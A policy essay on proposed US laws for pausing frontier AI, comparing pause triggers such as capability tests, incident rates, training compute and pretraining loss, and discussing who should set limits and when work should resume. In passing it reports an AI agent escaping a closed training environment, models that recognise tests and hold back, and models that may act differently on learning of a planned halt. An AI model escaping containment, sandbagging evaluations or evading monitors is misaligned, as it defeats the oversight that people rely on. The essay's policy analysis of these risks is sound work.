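Emergency powers are harder to restrain this way. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that federal and Californian proposals assume somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe but don't specify what evidence would count. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can list every emergency in advance. But an emergency order could expire after, say, 30 days unless the department published its evidence. That period would have covered the whole of the June halt.

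**Large companies could capture the regulator.** In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This came about a month after Amodei had asked governments to help slow the industry down, which is a good reason to read the companies' bills as carefully as their essays.

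Private verifiers are the most obvious way regulatory capture could happen. Under FRONTIER's July text, a developer hires its own verifier, so the verifier has a reason to please its client. Karpf's concern about Arthur Andersen applies here too, although the regulator could revoke a verifier's licence. Government evaluators do not have this conflict of interest, but they may want jobs at the companies later.

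A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also asked Congress to let states go further. Letting states do so is a useful protection, because a company that captured the federal regulator would still have to deal with California and New York.

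Burdensome rules can also protect large companies from small competitors. FRONTIER's July text is meant to avoid this by covering only developers that spend heavily on AI research. A small firm could train modest models without hiring a verifier, but one of those models might be more capable than expected for its budget.

**The rules would start too late.** Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if the president signed it on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027. Amodei has forecast that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027.

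The reason for the delay is that the July bill gives a new office more work than it could do well in three months. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, lists the office's duties as writing the rules, licensing every verifier, reviewing every incident report, adjusting the thresholds and advising on emergency orders.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary the emergency power almost immediately, which answers part of the objection. But for the first year and a half, the Secretary would have no embedded evaluators and would depend largely on what the companies chose to report. Congress could improve on this by bringing in the evaluators first, since they can start observing before the standards are set.

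### The prospects after the November elections

As of September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a bill for an AI kill switch, and senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their safety bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators expected none of these bills to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

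Democrats then won both houses by wide margins in November. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI seemed to have decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more favorable to them, since most are Democrats and their party will be in the majority. They will still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, which would take many Republican votes. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one.

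Trump's record doesn't make clear whether he would sign. He dismissed the companies' warnings in September, yet his administration stopped two models in June and has been vetting others since. MONITOR would put much of that practice into law, which might make it acceptable to him. But he can already halt a model by letter, so he might see little benefit in a law that specifies when he may do so.

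Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued in an essay for Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. His approach sounds closer to FRONTIER than to a growth limit, and a bill that needs Republican votes may well lose the pacing powers that make the SAFE AI Act resemble a conditional pause.

The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a deadline that falls before the new Congress meets.

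## Measuring when to stop and when to resume

None of the three bills to regulate frontier AI would pause training automatically. An official would first have to decide that a catastrophe was imminent or that a model fell below some standard, while the company's lawyers argued otherwise. With a measurable trigger, most of that argument happens earlier, before anyone knows whose model will set it off. Rivals can also check whether a company stopped when it should have.

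A trigger for a pause can fail by missing a dangerous model, stopping a harmless one, or revealing a real danger too late for anyone to act on it. The main candidate triggers are tests of dangerous capability, incidents, growth in training compute, and general capability.

### What each trigger detects

**Tests of dangerous capability** measure harmful abilities directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with a model and some without. If 10% succeed unaided and 30% succeed with the model, the model has tripled their chances. Many companies name in advance the abilities they would find intolerable without safeguards.

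These tests miss any danger that nobody thought to test for, and they understate what a model can do if it recognises a test and holds back. They can also raise false alarms, because a simulation may leave out the hardest part of the real task, such as obtaining the materials. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* quotes an AI commentator called vogel, who compares tests in which models hack their way out of a closed system to locking a violent drunk in a liquor store. On this view, the results show what a hacker could get a model to do, but not what the model would do in ordinary use. That is a fair point about the model's goals, but a regulator worried about hackers would still want these results to set off the trigger.

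**Incidents** are harder to dismiss as artificial. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But an incident reveals a danger only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious failure is irreversible. And if every reported incident could lead to a halt, companies would have a strong reason to report fewer of them.

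A simple count of incidents is also misleading. If companies run three times as many agents and each is half as likely to misbehave, the number of incidents rises by 50% even though the agents have become safer. A better trigger would be the number of serious incidents per million hours of use.

**Training compute** has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for limits on computing power, gives the example of a ban on training runs above 10^27 arithmetic operations. If a developer uses a large model to produce training data for a small one, the operations for both count towards the small model's total. But discarded models don't count, so a developer could train ten models just under the limit, keep the best and report only that one.

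A compute limit also goes out of date. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a training run of fixed size achieved as much in 2025 as one 44 times larger would have in 2019. Their runs were far smaller than those used for frontier models, so the figure may differ for the largest models. A compute limit can also cause false alarms, since a huge model that only forecasts the weather could exceed it.

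A measure of **general capability** combines many tests into one score for the finished model, so it picks up improvements that a count of operations misses. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. But a single score can miss the danger of a model that is mediocre at most things and superb at hacking, and it can raise a false alarm when a model has only improved at something harmless.

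Whether a pause is triggered can also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, a set of programming tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Tests also become less useful as models approach the highest possible score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a question-and-answer exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and a rule that paused development at 95% would never take effect, however capable models became.

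A regulator could use several triggers together. Suppose two tests each miss 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Pausing when either test raises an alarm cuts the misses to 9% but increases false alarms to 19%. Pausing only when both raise an alarm cuts false alarms to 1% but misses 51% of dangerous models. If missing a catastrophic model is much worse than delaying a safe one, pausing on either alarm is the better rule. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the other.

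### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a trigger based on general capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

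This would amount to a series of conditional pauses. Developers would pause on reaching a threshold and resume once they had demonstrated the safeguards, so the burden of proof would fall on them each time. But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Downes (2026), in a comment on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is hard to dispute for now, since nobody can enforce a limit without a number. Still, Altman and Brockman suggested how to measure progress towards a limit, which the July letter from AI employees had not done.

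### How perplexity works

Their metric comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that all developers should report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

A language model learns first by pretraining. It reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure its perplexity, researchers give it N tokens of new text and record the probability, p, that it gave to each correct token. Then

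perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. For a perplexity of 8, the loss is about 2.08.

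Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, which overfeed.news summarised in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns of this table convert them, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
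| The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

The differences in loss look small for what they represent. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A limit at 0.70 would therefore set a precise loss but give only a vague idea of how dangerous a model at that loss would be.

Perplexity is also an awkward way to compare AI with people, because even small, harmless language models guess the next token better than people do. Altman and Brockman could use it to tell which of two models is stronger, but they would need another measure of how far a model exceeds human ability.

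It does have practical advantages. A developer can measure it before the later stages of training, so it could give an earlier warning than tests on the finished model. It also reflects improvements in training methods, unlike compute, which only counts arithmetic operations. A METR employee, speaking personally, preferred it to compute for this reason, in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

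Comparing companies is harder. Mowshowitz notes that models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data, which changes their scores. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would correct for the different tokens, but not for the different data. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, and a model trained on similar code would do better without being more capable in general. Mowshowitz thinks that, at least initially, it is more important to track how each company's scores change over time.

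### Seven times faster

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. After February 2026, when the trend changed, it fell by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This makes it much harder to set limits in advance. Suppose that in 2025 a regulator had chosen 0.70 as the point at which developers must stop, and planned to write the detailed safety rules when models reached 0.76. The regulator would have had 2.7 years to write them at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

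The safety buffer would also be too small. If developers tested their models every six months, the loss would fall by 0.011 between tests at the old rate and by 0.078 at the new one. A buffer of 0.02 would have been ample in 2025, but in 2026 a model could pass one test and be far beyond the limit by the next. Developers could avoid this by testing every time the loss fell by 0.01, but they would then have to test about every three and a half weeks instead of about twice a year.

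The new rate may not last. METR had scores for only 13 models, and OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, progress should slow again once the company has caught up. But this would also be a good example of an overhang, since the loss barely moved for a long time and then fell rapidly. A pause would probably end with a similar burst of progress.

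### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site Phoenix described them in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

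Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Companies could also game the measure by changing their training methods so that the loss is worse but the model is just as capable. They would give up almost nothing by doing this.

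Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that do things people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki partly answers the first objection, because he proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity alone would miss. At a fixed perplexity, the scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rose about half as fast on Epoch's index as the best open-weight scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this result applies to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could slow AI progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure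 that the result applies to them, especially if they responded to the cap by putting far more effort into later training.

That would still be a large slowdown, much larger than anything the companies have done voluntarily. But it would slow progress rather than pause it. To stop progress altogether, a government would have to limit later training too.

Outside evaluators can deal with gaming more easily if they work inside the company. They could ask why a new model predicted text worse than a smaller one did, and look at what changed in its training. They would need to understand training about as well as the company's own researchers, which brings back the problem of what to pay evaluators.

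The objection about reinforcement learning is the hardest to answer, because even an honest company would have the same incentive. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions are sensible but have weaknesses too. For example, Anthropic's figures for its staff in June ranged from four times as much output to eight times as much code, depending on what it counted. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work on new models and progress in monitoring them deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

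Recent history supports using more than one measure. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while Epoch's index sped up sharply. In 2026 pretraining loss fell rapidly, while Epoch's index kept to its earlier trend. A regulator who watched only one measure would have missed one of these two accelerations. METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which might explain the mismatch, as the Swedish site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

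### Who should set the limits

No measurement can determine how much risk is acceptable. Altman and Brockman think society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society needs a way to decide. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September 2026 essay in the magazine Noema.

A citizens' assembly is usually a group of a hundred or so people chosen by lottery to resemble the population. They hear from experts, discuss the question over several weekends and make recommendations. Members own few shares in AI companies and have no election to win, so they are harder to influence through money or careers than executives and politicians. But the organisers choose the experts and can steer the outcome that way.

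Antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, doubts that committees can handle this kind of issue. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a report of a long conversation about pausing, antra argues that committees have done good only on questions that were uncontentious or out of the public eye. Ireland is a counterexample. Its assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, one of the most contentious issues in Irish politics, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. The French climate convention of 2019–20 went less well. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals unfiltered, but his government weakened or dropped many of them, so an assembly on AI would need a firmer promise.

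An assembly would also be slow. The Irish assembly spent about five months on abortion. At the rate METR calculated for 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall by 0.065 in that time, which is more than the drop from 0.76 to 0.70. So an assembly could not reasonably decide whether to halt each new model, but it could decide in advance how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept for a given benefit, and leave evaluators to translate that into test scores. Ordinary people are well qualified to decide how much risk to accept. Few of them could judge whether a loss of 0.70 is dangerous, but experts can't currently judge that either.

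### What would have to change before work resumes

A pause usually can't end when the measurement that triggered it falls back below the limit. A model with a loss of 0.69 will still have that loss after a year's pause, and it will still contain the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Only the precautions around it can improve. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

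Effective monitoring is a good condition for ending a pause because researchers can test it during the pause by having a model attempt forbidden actions and counting how many the monitors catch. The standard for resuming should be higher than the standard for stopping. If developers had to stop when monitors caught fewer than 90% of attempts and could resume at 90%, ordinary variation between tests might make the industry stop and restart several times a year. Requiring 97% to resume would prevent most of these restarts.

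In *Stop!*, the technology investor Ralston (2026) asks AI researchers to stop working on recursive self-improvement until there is clear evidence that the resulting systems are safe. He thinks specialised models could still save lives in the meantime.

Evidence of safety is expensive to produce. If a model completes n independent test tasks without a serious failure, researchers can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below

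3 / n

To show that a model fails seriously in fewer than one in a million tasks, testers would need three million tasks without a serious failure. Even then, agents that carried out a billion tasks could fail seriously up to 1,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the tests. Good behaviour in tests, however many there were, would therefore be a weak condition for ending a pause on its own, and the condition should also require precautions that work when the model misbehaves.

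In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes an exit condition that depends mainly on China's willingness to slow down, rather than on safety. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, even if their models were no safer than before. Lifland would accept that because he thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and a unilateral pause can't last that long.

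### Would development ever restart?

Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, argues that the risk of never restarting AI development after a pause is low. A LessWrong essay from 30 November replies that a pause would end the investment that drives AI progress.

The invented numbers for the two-year pause show how low the risk has to be. Going ahead immediately was worth 80, pausing first was worth 86, and never building advanced AI was worth 0. If q is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, pausing is worth

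86 × (1 − q)

which is more than 80 as long as q is below about 7%. So a modest chance of never restarting would be enough to cancel the benefit of that pause.

The essay's worry about investment is reasonable, but a loss of investment seems more likely to slow the restart than to prevent it. Investors pay for enormous data centres because they expect the next model to earn more than the last. If a law forbade the next model, they would put their money elsewhere, engineers would find other jobs and chip factories would lose orders. Companies could keep selling their existing models, though, and Ralston points out that people have only begun to use what those models can do. The methods for training stronger ones would still exist, and so would the profits from being first to restart.

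Most earlier pauses ended. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most of the work resumed after scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in 1975. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017.

Nuclear power is a less comforting example. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, although no law forbade them, because of high costs and public fear after the Three Mile Island accident. This comparison is probably better for the essay's argument than the one with biology, because frontier AI depends on private investors, as nuclear plants did, while biologists rely largely on public grants. Grace is more likely to be right about a pause of a year or two with a clear exit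 condition than about one long enough for investors to give up on AI.

### What people would do during a pause

Antra predicts that politics would make a pause virtually impossible to lift, but also that nobody could regulate the training of new AI for more than three or four years before somebody defected. These predictions are in tension, because if the second is true, a pause can't stop AI for good. Both could still be true if the ban continued to bind law-abiding developers while others ignored it, which would be worse than either outcome alone.

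The argument about defection depends on how a pause would change incentives. According to antra, few people outside the leading companies work seriously on better training methods, because everybody expects those companies to get there first. Such research doesn't need enormous computing power, and is neglected mostly because it is unprofitable. If the leading companies had to stop, it would become profitable for anyone willing to break the rules, and people would pay more for chips that no government was tracking. AI is also useful in secret, whereas a nuclear weapon is useful mostly as a deterrent, which works only if enemies know about it.

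This is a serious problem for a long pause, which is why the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would restrict research as well as training. It matters less for a pause of a few months, which might end before a secret project could catch up. Antra also thinks strict human control would give AI systems a reason to treat people as adversaries. That is more speculative, but a company could test for it by checking whether models behave differently when they learn of a planned halt.

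Law-abiding companies would also respond to incentives. A developer approaching a threshold might train just short of it and spend the rest of its money on whatever the rule didn't cover, as Kaplan expects with reinforcement learning. It might rush to finish a large training run before a pause began. Established businesses that felt threatened by AI might lobby to prolong a pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

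Antra agrees that AI is advancing too fast and expects more incidents, but argues that a pause would make things worse. In antra's view, even a 50% chance of good regulation after an incident would leave a 50% chance of regulation that permanently damaged the prospects for safe AI, and antra doesn't see why anybody would take that bet. Whether it is worth taking depends on how likely the current course is to end badly. Somebody should take the bet if they put that chance at 70%, but not if they put it at 10%.

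The author had supported a pause but became more cautious about one after the conversation. The author still thought a pause could create good incentives if people worked out the details before a crisis, and sketched a plan that began with government approval of new models in 2026 and slowed development sharply from 2028. Antra objected that too many things would have to go right. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that all five succeed is only 33%. But some steps would be worth taking even if the others failed. For example, developers could publish their loss curves and agree on how to test their monitors without pausing first.
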